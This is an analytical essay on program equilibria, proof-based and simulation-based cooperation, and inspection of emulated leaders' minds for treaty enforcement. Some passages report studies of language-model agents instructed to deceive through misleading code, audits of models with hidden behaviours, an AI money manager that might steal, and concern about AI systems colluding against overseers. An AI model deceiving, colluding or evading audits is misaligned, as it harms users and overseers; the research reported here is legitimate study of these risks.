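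### Proofs of limited length

No computer can search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch studied a FairBot that checks only proofs of up to k characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent will cooperate. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such programs cooperate with each other if k is large enough. The theorem does not give a minimum value for k.

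He also proved that many different programs cooperate with each other if they follow the same fairness principle, by which each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Each program has to be allowed longer proofs when it faces an opponent with a longer program. Under his most favourable assumption about how efficiently a system can check its own proofs, the extra allowance has to grow slightly faster than the length of the opponent's program.

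Critch considers an objection that recalls Kavka's toxin. Suppose the two programs run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Once A's program has found its proof, B's program could apparently print "defect" and collect 3, since nothing it prints can now affect A. But a program that did this would have a different text, and A's program would have found no proof of cooperation in it. An emulated leader might well reconsider its promise at the last moment. That reconsideration would also result from the contents of its file, so a proof that it will keep the promise would have to cover every line of thought that might lead it to break the promise.

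### DupocBot against CupodBot

Programs with different defaults can do badly against each other. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is the version of FairBot that searches only for proofs of limited length. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that the other will defect. A government that followed DupocBot's rule would demand proof of good faith, while one that followed CupodBot's would cooperate until it had proof of bad faith. In 2022, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell listed the outcome of a game between DupocBot and CupodBot as an open problem.

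*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solves it for an exactly specified proof system. In that system, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates for every k, so with the payoffs above DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0.

The argument relies on a symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot turns it into CupodBot, and vice versa. Because the proof system treats the two actions alike, the same swap turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. Suppose DupocBot found a proof that CupodBot cooperates. Swapping the actions would give an equally long proof that DupocBot defects. CupodBot would find that proof and defect, contradicting what DupocBot had proved. So DupocBot never finds such a proof, and it always defects. CupodBot never finds a proof that DupocBot defects either, because the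 swap would turn it into the proof just ruled out. CupodBot therefore cooperates, but DupocBot cannot prove this within its own length limit, however large that limit is.

Duclaux and colleagues checked this result and the rest of their theory in Lean, a programming language in which a small core program verifies every step of a proof. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. Readers don't have to trust the agents, only Lean itself, ten of the team's own definitions, and an existing library of formal logic. About 96,000 of the lines prove, for proofs of limited length, the assumption in step 1 of Löb's argument that a system can verify its own proofs with limited resources.

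The checking also exposed an error in the earlier literature. Critch, Dennis and Russell had described a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection, and stated that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every program if its limit is large enough. Governments could also misjudge the programs they sign up to, since specialists misjudged one whose rule fits in a sentence.

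One unresolved match-up pits DupocBot against a program that cooperates with everything except an exact copy of CupodBot. That program cooperates with DupocBot, but only because its search for a proof that DupocBot is CupodBot fails. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would need to prove, in at most k characters, that a search through all proofs of up to k characters fails. Whether a proof that short exists is tied to an unsolved question about how many characters a system needs to prove that it has no contradiction of a given length. If the proof is short enough, both programs cooperate; otherwise, DupocBot defects and the other program gets 0.

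The same question affects PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues expected versions with limited proofs to behave like the originals, given the right settings. Duclaux and colleagues examined a version with one limit for both of its checks. It cooperates with itself and with DupocBot if the necessary proofs fit within the limit, and otherwise defects against both. So the table's entries for PrudentBot against itself and FairBot may not hold for a version that could run on a real computer.

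The paper's experiments also address which of the many equilibria players would reach, a question the folk theorem leaves open. The experiments simulated populations made up of eight programs, playing a game with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, in which a program became more common when it earned more than the average. Every population ended up fully cooperative, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. With ten programs, 97.5% of populations became fully cooperative. This is mildly encouraging, but the result depends on the choice of programs, and two states negotiating one treaty do not have generations in which to discard programs that do badly. The paper goes on to study programs that know only part of each other's text.

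### Is a leader like one of these programs?

A program in these games receives one input, the other program's text, and returns one of two actions. An emulated leader would receive years of news, advice and provocation, and whether it had cooperated would depend on everything it did in response. A proof that A's leader will keep its promise would have to cover every sequence of experiences the leader might have, or at least every sequence that both sides accept as realistic.

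The proof would also be long. As Duclaux and colleagues measure length, a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and a statement about one particular leader has to specify that leader's mind. Even at one character for each synapse in a human brain, the statement alone would be about a hundred trillion characters long, and learned connections follow no simple pattern that would shorten it much. A computer could store a text of that size, but finding a proof would be much harder. Duclaux and colleagues call the proof searches computationally impractical even for their toy programs, so they worked out the results mathematically without running them. A's government might help by finding the proof itself and handing it over with the file, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

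If the emulation is noisy, one might be able to prove only that the leader keeps its promise with a probability of, say, at least 99%. Oesterheld describes how to prove such things about simple programs by treating the random numbers as an additional input and counting the cases in which the program cooperates. This works for a program that makes one random choice at the start, but an emulation might make billions of them every second. Engineers could fix the sequence of random numbers in advance, which would make the emulation exactly repeatable but no easier to reason about.

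Löb's argument works for two FairBots because anyone can see from their text that each will cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will. The largest gap between FairBots and emulated leaders is that someone would first have to prove that each leader has this disposition and that nothing else in its mind would override it. The inspectors already had to establish this, but Löb's argument would require mathematical certainty. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that much work remains to connect their toy programs to large neural networks, and a scanned brain is probably harder still, because nobody designed it.

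One way around the problem is to prove something about a simpler program. A's engineers could run the leader inside a short program that passes on the leader's orders unless they would break the treaty. B would then need a proof only about the short program. However, this makes the leader's motives irrelevant, and it protects B only if A's armed forces obey only the short program.

### Why similar minds are easier

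The easiest case is two leaders that run from the same file, because files can be compared without understanding their contents. A state that secretly planned to defect would have to submit a different file, which the comparison would reveal. Noise would do little harm. If two copies cooperate when their files match, but each fails to do so 5% of the time, their average payoff is 1.95, compared with 2 if they never failed.

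But matching files guarantee only that the two leaders reason alike. Two copies of an opportunist would both defect. Barasz and colleagues quote Howard's account of an argument Anatol Rapoport made in the 1960s. It compares two fully rational players to two good students given the same arithmetic problem, who must arrive at the same answer. If each player knows that the other will do whatever it does, the only possible outcomes are 2 each for cooperating or 1 each for defecting, so both should cooperate. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is valid. A leader who accepts it would cooperate with its copy, while one who thinks its choice cannot affect the copy's would defect, and so would the copy.

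The students also need to be given the same sum, but in the rising-state example the leaders face different decisions. A's leader has to decide whether to keep a promise, and B's leader has to decide whether to attack. If both were copies of one person, B's leader could ask itself what it would do in A's position. That would be better evidence than it could get about a stranger, although people often mispredict their own behaviour, and the copies would become less alike as they governed different countries.

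Rival states are unlikely to choose copies of the same person as their leaders. They might more plausibly give two copies of one mediator a narrow task, such as deciding whether a treaty has been broken. Shulman's proposal for joint inspection teams is similar, although it draws the teams from each side's own copies.

Emulations of two different people would have almost nothing in common that a text comparison could use. Their brains would be wired differently, and the two states might also use different scanning methods or storage formats. Copy-matching would therefore fail. Only something like FairBot's method could work, and it would require proving things about a brain, which is difficult. FairBots with different axioms can cooperate if those axioms have enough in common, and two leaders would likewise need to agree on what counts as good evidence about a mind.

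However, B needs to be only about 63% confident that A's leader is bound. Evidence well short of proof could justify that confidence, even if the two leaders' minds are very different.

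## What if inspection is partial, or consists of running copies?

B could learn a lot about A's leader without proving anything, by running copies of the leader in staged crises. This method also gives the same result for two leaders who act alike, however differently their brains are wired. It runs into trouble when A's leader makes decisions by running a copy of B's leader.

### Two leaders who run each other

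Suppose each leader will cooperate only if a copy of the other cooperates. A's leader runs a copy of B's leader. That copy has to decide too, so it runs a copy of A's leader, which runs a copy of B's, and so on. No copy ever reaches a decision, so neither leader does.

In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a remedy called the ε-grounded Fair Bot. With a probability ε (epsilon) chosen in advance, this program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies its move. If both players submit it, the programs run each other in a chain that has a chance ε of ending at each run, so it ends after 1/ε runs on average, or ten if ε is 0.1. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that ran it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate.

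To see whether a player would gain by submitting something else, take the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 again. Against a program that always defects, the Fair Bot cooperates only when it doesn't look, so the defector gets on average

3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

This is no more than the 2 points for mutual cooperation as long as ε is at most one half. Cooperating only some of the time doesn't beat full cooperation either, because cooperating with probability p gives an average payoff of 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which rises with p whenever ε is below one half. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 that Oesterheld uses, the limit on ε is two-thirds.

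A smaller ε means less blind trust but a longer chain of runs. For emulated leaders, each run would be a whole mind facing a staged decision, and with ε at 0.01 the chain would average a hundred runs.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* treats the chain as an imaginary repeated game. The last program to start makes the first move, and each program above it responds to the move below. Since each program sees only one earlier move, it cannot punish an older offence. With three players, the process can also branch forever. If every program runs both of the others, each run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is more than one when ε is below one half.

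Running a copy of only one other player, chosen at random, stops the branching but can leave a player unsure whom to punish. In the paper's example, player 1 can punish either player 2 or player 3. If player 1 sees a copy of player 2 defect, player 2 may be cheating, or it may be punishing player 3 for cheating further down the chain. Three governments that police a treaty by running copies of each other's leaders could have the same problem.

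Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which governments might take from a public lottery. The numbers fix how many rounds of the imaginary game have already happened, and each program replays all of those rounds with every player to obtain the whole history. No program can determine whether it is the real one or a simulation. The replaying always ends because each simulated program is at an earlier round than the program that runs it.

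With shared random numbers, programs of this kind can make any achievable outcome stable if it gives each player more than their threat point. Without shared random numbers, these programs can support more outcomes than the 2019 program, but not all those covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. Which outcomes other simulating programs could add is still unknown.

### How often must inspection catch a cheat?

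In Oesterheld's program, a defector escapes detection with probability ε. Any imperfect inspection raises the same question of how much escape the deal can tolerate. Let T be the payoff for undetected cheating, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, and P the payoff for mutual defection. If B catches a would-be cheat with probability q, and defects in response, the cheat gets qP + (1 − q)T on average. An honest leader gets R. Honesty pays at least as well when

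q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, the chance of detection must be at least 0.5, which is equivalent to the limit on ε. If undetected cheating has a payoff of 20 instead of 3, the chance must be at least 18/19, or about 0.95. A surprise attack that wins a war outright is closer to the second case.

Inspection can also accuse an honest leader by mistake. Call the probability of this f, and suppose that a falsely accused leader gets S. An honest leader then averages R − f(R − S), and the condition becomes

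q ≥ [T − R + f(R − S)]/(T − P).

The table applies both formulas to the prisoner's dilemma, to a version with a larger temptation, and to the rising state, where an accusation leads to war.

| | Undetected cheating (T) | Keeping the deal (R) | Cheat caught (P) | Falsely accused (S) | Catch rate needed, no false alarms | Catch rate needed, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 60% |
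| Rising state | 8.4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 76% |
| Large temptation | 20 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 95% | 96% |

False alarms hardly change the required catch rate when the temptation is large, but in the rising-state example, every false alarm that B acts on starts a war between two states that had a sound deal.

False alarms can also lead B to ignore accusations. Suppose 1 leader in 100 is a cheat, and B's inspection catches 95% of cheats and wrongly accuses 5% of honest leaders. Among 10,000 leaders, it would accuse 95 cheats and 495 honest leaders, so an accused leader would be honest 84% of the time. B does better to keep the peace whenever the chance that a leader is honest is above 63%, so it should ignore the accusation. This brings back Bagwell's difficulty. Inspection with false alarms can deter most cheating but not all of it, because accusations are worth acting on only if enough leaders cheat.

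B could catch more cheats by repeating a weak test, but would also accuse more honest leaders. For example, a test might catch a cheat half the time and wrongly accuse 5% of honest leaders. If B runs it six times and treats any failure as guilt, B catches 98% of cheats, which is enough even when the payoff from cheating is 20. But B also accuses 26% of honest leaders. This assumes that each run has a fresh chance of catching the cheat, so repetition would not help catch a leader who waits for six secret words before cheating.

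Running copies has a weakness when the leader's choices are partly random, either because the emulation is noisy or because the leader decides by tossing a coin. Suppose B runs one copy and cooperates if the copy does. If the leader tosses a coin, the copy's toss is independent of the leader's, so the leader gets each of the four payoffs a quarter of the time. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the average is 1.5, less than the 2 for honest cooperation. But if the payoff for undetected cheating is 20 instead of 3, the average is 5.75, and tossing a coin is better for the leader than cooperating. Oesterheld's program fails here too, however small ε is, because it relies on a single run.

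B can fix this by running several copies and cooperating only if all of them do. A leader who defects with a small probability d gains 18 each time it gets away with it, or about 18d on average. Each of B's n copies also defects with probability d, and the leader loses 2 when one does, or about 2dn on average. Defecting therefore stops being profitable when n is at least 9. But running nine copies would wrongly condemn an honest leader more often. If noise makes an honest leader's copies defect 1% of the time, at least one of the nine will defect in about 9% of inspections. If both sides run nine copies of each other, the process branches because each copy runs nine more, so they would need something like the shared random numbers.

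### Paying for a simulation

So far B has run copies for free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn exactly what the other will do. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage it. If Bobble is honest, they split a profit of $50,000. If it is dishonest, it takes both the savings and the profit, $150,000 in total. Alice expects theft, so she keeps her money in the bank.

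Now Bobble shares some of its code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sealed environment and see whether it will steal. One equilibrium is much the same as before: Bobble is very likely to steal, and Alice doesn't check. In the other, Bobble steals only 7% of the time, and Alice pays for the simulation five times out of six and trusts Bobble without checking the rest of the time.

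These numbers come from each player making the other indifferent. If Alice trusts Bobble without simulating it, she has a 7% chance of losing $100,000, an average loss of $7,000, which is what the simulation costs. Bobble earns $25,000 by being honest and averages the same by stealing, which earns it $150,000 one time in six. Compared with no deal, Alice is better off by $16,250 on average and Bobble by $25,000.

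Alice's rate of five-sixths is the required catch rate from the formula above, (150 − 25)/(150 − 0). It depends on Bobble's temptation, not on the price of simulating. If the price fell to $1,000, Alice would check just as often, and Bobble would steal 1% of the time instead of 7%. By the same reasoning, in the rising-state example, B would inspect A's leader 73% of the time. B loses 3.4 by trusting a pretender, so if each inspection reduced B's payoff by 0.1, or 1% of the territory's total value, A's leader would pretend to be bound about 3% of the time.

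Kovařík and colleagues prove that the example generalises. If a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, and simulation takes few enough resources, then the option to simulate creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the original game. The rising state's problem is mostly of this kind, so this result is the strongest theoretical support for inspection by copying.

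Other games turn out worse. When one player's gain is the other's loss, only the player who simulates can benefit. In another game, the simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1 if neither can simulate. If the simulator can see the other player's choice, the other player can settle on a different action, and the simulator's best reply then gives the simulator 1 and the other player 2. The simulator can therefore lose even though simulating is free and optional. An emulated leader might gain at a rival's expense in the same way, by opening its mind and letting the rival see a firm resolve to take more.

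Inspection can also leave both players worse off. In one example, two people could start a business that earns each of them 100, and one would protect their share with a four-letter password. The other person would be foolish to guess it, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a failed attempt leads to prison. But if that person can run a copy of their partner and watch it choose the password, the theft is certain, so the business never starts. A leader's file holds many more secrets, such as war plans. If B could read those while checking A's promise, A may refuse a treaty that requires inspection.

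The good results assume that the simulation is perfect and predicts even the other player's random choices. The simulated player also must not be able to tell whether it is in a simulation. Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to ensure as AI agents grow more capable. They also note that the other party might supply fake code, or change the code after sharing it.

### When each side gets only a rough impression

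A simulation can be accurate and still omit the situation that matters. Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency by giving a program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's text. The belief lists the programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. At one extreme it identifies the opponent exactly, and at the other it is the same whoever the opponent is.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that even plentiful information about a program can be useless. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but takes whatever action the player wants. Then, if players don't randomise their choice of program, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both defect. B might know the childhood memories, speaking style and tax views of A's leader and gain nothing, because a leader who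 will break the treaty could have the same ones. They give testing as an example, which the leader who waits for six secret words illustrates.

Their experiments measure how much transparency cooperation needs when the information does bear on behaviour. They used the same eight programs and payoffs as under full transparency, but each program now had a caution level, the minimum probability of facing an opponent it was willing to cooperate with that it required before cooperating. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removed, and varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. One kind of signal was based on how differently two programs behaved, and the other on how different their code was. For each setting, they worked out all the equilibria and ran the same kind of population simulation as before.

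Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. At a caution level of 0.8 with signals about behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. Less cautious programs needed less transparency. At a caution level of 0.5, the critical transparency was 0.14 for signals about behaviour and 0.07 for signals about code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

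| Caution level | Signal | Transparency at which full cooperation appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Code | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | Behaviour | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | Behaviour | 0.48 |
| 1 | Either | 1 |

Below the critical level, nearly all populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled. The figures also assume that certain short proofs do not exist. Whether they exist is the unsolved question that affected PrudentBot. If they do, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single clear threshold.

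The low thresholds, which would help leaders who can read each other only a little, may not carry over to emulated minds. The programs knew that their opponent was one of eight, and three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of eight equally likely programs. B has no such list for A's leader, so it is unclear what would count as 48% of the way to knowing that leader's mind. I would therefore take the existence of a sharp threshold more seriously than its position. Duclaux and colleagues were also worried about AI systems colluding against the people overseeing them, so in their setting cooperation is the bad result.

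A simpler kind of partial transparency gives each side one number. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each player's policy receives a noisy measure of how much the two policies differ. A policy cooperates if that measure is below its threshold and defects otherwise. The difference can be as simple as the gap between the two thresholds.

This can sustain cooperation because a player who becomes less cooperative also becomes less similar to the other. Suppose both thresholds are 1 and the noise adds a uniformly random amount between 0 and 1 to the gap. Both players then always cooperate. If A lowers its threshold to 0.9, B sees a gap of 0.1 plus noise and cooperates 90% of the time. A cooperates 80% of the time, because its threshold is lower and the gap is larger. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, A gains 0.2 by cooperating less and loses 0.2 because B cooperates less, so it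 breaks even. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it gains 0.2 and loses 0.3, so it does better keeping its threshold at 1.

The players don't need to understand each other if they have a measure of difference that changes when, and only when, one of them becomes more inclined to cheat. That is a demanding requirement for two heads of state, who may differ in language, religion and temperament but be equally likely to keep treaties, or be alike in everything except their inclination to cheat. The rising and declining states also face different decisions, so it isn't obvious what similarity between their policies would mean.

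### Language models that read each other's programs

Game theorists used to work out by hand what such programs would do. Language models can now write and read the programs, so experiments can test whether a reader without a proof can judge an opponent's code well enough to cooperate. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models read code, using 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model had to predict from the code whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

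The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the comments and descriptive strategy names removed, and 84.2% of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a random string. Weaker models did much better when told to reason step by step, and one improved from 40.2% to 79.7%. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict, so noisy emulations may also be harder to predict.

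The 88% accuracy reflects both missed cheats and false alarms, so it isn't directly comparable with the catch rates above. As a rough guide, it would be plenty for the ordinary prisoner's dilemma but too low when the payoff for cheating is 20. These programs also weren't trying to fool anyone.

In the second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play each other over ten rounds of rewriting, and each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped, including through misleading code. The researchers ran each pairing ten times, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a game of collecting coins on a grid, where a player loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour.

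The deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents, and the honest ones lost only moderately to them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to simulate which type would spread over many generations. In the coin game, the purely self-interested agents took over from every starting mixture, but in the prisoner's dilemma, both an honest population and a deceptive one were stable.

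In the first round, the programs also examined each other's code heavily while running, but in later rounds they mostly stopped and relied much more on how the opponent had behaved. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on variants of a simple rule that copies the other player's last move. Two states facing a single irreversible decision could not do this, so the first round is more relevant to them.

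Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini read the other agent's code and write the best reply to it, revising the reply after seeing the results. The agents quickly found the best joint outcome in three simple coordination games. In a harder game of gathering food together on a grid, their results were unstable and got worse in the later stages. Both agents wanted the same outcome in all four games, so the experiment tests whether agents can understand each other's code, not whether they can trust it.

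These results bear only weakly on emulated people, because the models were reading short programs with explicit rules, while a leader's disposition to keep a promise is spread across the connections of a brain. The audits of AI models with hidden behaviours are a closer comparison, because the investigators also had to find a disposition that nobody had written out. AuditBench's investigator succeeded 58% of the time with its best tool. If treaty inspectors caught cheats at that rate and raised no false alarms, they could sustain cooperation in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma but not the rising state's promise, which needs a 73% detection rate.

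## Which causes of war would open and editable minds remove?

Catching three in four cheats would be enough to protect the rising state's promise, but not every war comes from a promise that one side might break. Fearon also attributes wars to bluffing about resolve, secrets about military strength, and prizes that two states cannot share. Motive editing and inspection act on what is in a leader's head, such as an intention to attack or a willingness to accept losses. They cannot change how many missiles a country has or how well its army fights, although a leader's memories may be evidence about both.

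### Promises a leader could edit itself to keep

Preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over strategic territory all arise because one side would gain by breaking a promise, and Powell put disputes over indivisible prizes in the same group. The table shows how much that side would gain in each case, assuming a territory worth 10 and a war that costs each side 2.

| Cause of war | Situation | Promise | Gain from breaking it |
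|---|---|---|---|
| Rising rival | A's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 to 0.7 | A will take only 0.3 | 6 |
| Strategic ground | A gets 0.6, including a hilltop that raises its chance from 0.5 to 0.7 | A will ask for no more | 3 |
| Indivisible prize | Evenly matched states hold an even lottery | The loser will hand over the prize | 3 |
| First strike | Evenly matched states share equally, and whoever attacks first wins with a chance of 0.75 | Neither will attack first | 0.5 |

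A leader will keep the promise if their aversion to breaking it is larger than the last figure. When a rival is rising, inspection without the edit doesn't help, because it would only confirm that A will demand more when it can.

The same is true of strategic territory. If the Finns had been able to inspect Stalin's mind in 1939, they might have learned that he wanted only the islands. But holding the islands could have given him reasons to want more, and only editing his mind would have protected Finland against that.

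Some prizes are indivisible only because a leader insists that they are. A leader who has sworn never to share a holy city could edit away the conviction behind the oath and accept joint administration. Editing can't make a throne divisible, but the two sides could draw lots for it if each leader were edited to be averse to keeping the throne after losing the draw.

Preventing first strikes would take the smallest edit. Each leader needs only a mild reluctance to attack first, which need not weaken its readiness to fight back. Editing one leader could be enough. If only A's leader is bound, B will accept a share of 5.5 instead of attacking, because it would expect the same from striking first. That leaves A with 4.5, more than the 3 it would expect from an open war on equal terms. The difficulty is checking the edit quickly enough, because an attack might take an hour and last month's inspection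 might be out of date.

### Bluffing and secrets about strength

Inspection alone, without editing, could address only one cause of war, which is uncertainty about resolve. In Slantchev's example, A risks war by demanding the whole territory because it cannot tell whether B's costs are high or low. If A could read B's mind, it would demand the whole territory when B's costs were high and $7.5 billion when they were low, and there would be no war.

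A would collect the whole benefit. Its average payoff would rise from $8.35 billion to $9.25 billion, while B would still get nothing if its costs are high and $2.5 billion if they are low. Suppose instead that A thinks there is a 70% chance that B's costs are low. Demanding everything would then bring A only $6.15 billion on average, so it would play safe and ask for $7.5 billion. If B's costs were in fact high, it would keep $2.5 billion that it could not have defended. It would lose all of that by opening its mind, because showing a rival that you are sincere also shows it the worst deal you would accept.

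However, B may not be able to keep its mind closed. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk discuss an economic result known as unravelling. A strong country will prove its strength if it can and if it benefits, so others will conclude that a country that refuses is weak. In the same way, if A rewarded a resolute B even slightly for opening its mind, any B that kept its mind closed would look like a bluffer.

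Inspecting Russian leaders' resolve in July 1914 could have shown German leaders that Russia's warning was sincere. That might have ended their hope that Russia would back down, but it would not have eased their fear of Russia's growing power.

Inspection would help less with secrets about military strength, since it would reveal only what the leader believes. In 1904, Japanese inspectors would have found that Russian leaders sincerely expected to win, and that expectation was badly mistaken. A government could also keep its leader ignorant of a weapons programme, or give the leader false figures before the inspection. When the leader knows the truth, revealing it can destroy the advantage of keeping it secret. Assadi notes that the United States might find it hard to prove its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack without weakening that ability.

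### The military cost of openness

States already face this difficulty when they negotiate about weapons. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2% of its output, although rivals could often save money by agreeing to arm less. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why they seldom do. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting its rival inspect its forces.

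In their model, one state can arm and the other can monitor it. A deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned to attack than keep the deal. If openness did not make a state more vulnerable to attack, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, even if the arming state could quickly build a decisive weapon and its rival could respond only slowly. Under perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would get only what it would have got without a deal, and keeping the deal would save both sides the cost of arming.

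In the rising-state example, the better the deal is for A, the less A can safely reveal. If A promises to take 0.3, B gets 7 by keeping the peace. B currently has a 0.7 chance of winning, and would do better by attacking only if A's secrets raised that chance above 0.9. If A had promised to take 0.49, which B would also prefer to war without those secrets, the limit would be 0.71, barely above B's current chance.

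Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq is the clearest case. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States needed inspections to confirm the suspension, but it was also helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. He lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. The CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq obstructed the inspectors mostly at these sites, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

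The unravelling argument therefore fails when openness has other drawbacks, and a rival that relies on the argument can start a war by mistake. An inspection of Saddam's mind would have answered the Americans' question, but it would also have revealed his plan to restart the programmes and the weaknesses of his bodyguard. Editing could have removed the plan, but the bodyguard's arrangements would still have been unsafe to reveal.

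Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count, but not aircraft or armies. Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have shown how poorly prepared it was. France might then have stopped believing Britain's guarantee to defend it against Germany. An emulated leader may have similar secrets to keep from its allies, such as doubt that it would go to war for them.

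Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse when other secrets are kept in the same place as the thing being inspected. By that standard a leader's mind is close to the worst possible site, since it holds war plans, spies' names and negotiating limits along with the promise. It may also be impossible to take the information back, because a rival that has copied a leader's file can run it for as long as it likes. The rival could try a thousand offers on a thousand copies to find the worst one the leader would accept.

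Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind theft, because a thief could torture or enslave the copy, learn its secrets, or profit from skills that others had paid to develop. He also expects many defences against theft. Letting a rival inspect an emulation's mind file means giving up some of those defences, and a head of state has more secrets to lose than most people.

### Opening up only if the other side does

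*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) suggests that a state could decide how open to be based on what the other side has committed to do. In its example, two countries dispute a territory, and the first does not know whether the second has a strong or a weak army. The second also has a weak point in one of two places. The first would gain from a surprise attack on the right place but lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it won't guess. Inspectors who assess the army would also discover where the weak point is.

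Suppose the territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the second country would win with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak. If the first country thinks the chance that its rival is strong is below two-thirds, it does best to offer only 0.2. A strong rival refuses and fights, which is worth 0.6 to it and 0.2 to the first country. If the strong rival instead proved its strength through an inspection, it would be offered 0.6 but would then lose something to the surprise attack, so it prefers war.

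The countries can solve this by each submitting a device, such as a program, that reads the other's device before revealing anything. The second country's device reveals the army and the weak point only if the first country's device will offer 0.7 to a strong army and not exploit the weak point. If both submit such devices, the strong country gets 0.7 and the other gets 0.3, so each gains 0.1. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each side at least what it could get if the others did their best to punish it.

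They also describe a version for programs that simulate each other, based on Oesterheld's ε-grounded Fair Bot. Because each program reveals its secret unconditionally with a small probability ε, a cheat can gain a little, at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game when ε is 0.01. That may be acceptable in trade, but less so if the secret is the location of a country's missile submarines.

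Sharing the program may give the secret away. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping strategy and private information in separate modules, so that a player can expose one without the other. As far as anyone knows, a scanned brain isn't divided this way. DiGiovanni and Clifton also propose that copies of two agents meet in a sealed box, read each other completely, and report only what the agents' devices allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. This resembles Hanson's safe, but with a more complicated rule for what may leave it.

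Here emulated inspectors would have an advantage over human ones. Hanson imagines police who use short-lived copies to study private information and report only violations of the law. A treaty inspector could likewise study a leader's whole mind, report whether it had the promised aversion, and then be deleted with everything it had learned. But if A ran the computer, it could steal the mind of B's inspector or alter its report, and if B ran it, B would have the mind of A's leader. They might build the computer together, though either could hide sabotage in it of the kind the Underhanded C Contest demonstrated.

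DiGiovanni and Clifton note that no current institution or AI system has the transparency and commitment ability that their results assume. They also find that conditional disclosure is unnecessary in their war example if the strong country can prove its army's strength without revealing its weak point.

### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

Cryptographers can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince someone that a mathematical statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, you could convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The friend holds the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them to you again. You say whether they were swapped, and the friend repeats the test. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in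 a million. After twenty correct answers, your friend can be confident that the colours differ without learning which ball is which.

Assadi, citing the researcher Ben Garfinkel, speculates that such proofs, or privacy-preserving machine learning, might one day let states release all the information that matters for bargaining and nothing else. If A's leader were emulated, A could publish an encrypted version of the file and prove that a particular inspection program returns "bound" when run on it, without revealing anything else about the leader to B.

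A proof of this kind shows what the program returned, but not that the program can recognise a bound leader. Inspectors would still have to develop a reliable test for an aversion spread across a brain, and B would have less chance to notice anything the test missed. The proof is also about a file, so it gives only indirect evidence about missiles. Producing it takes much more computation than running the program, which may already involve simulating a human mind thousands of times.

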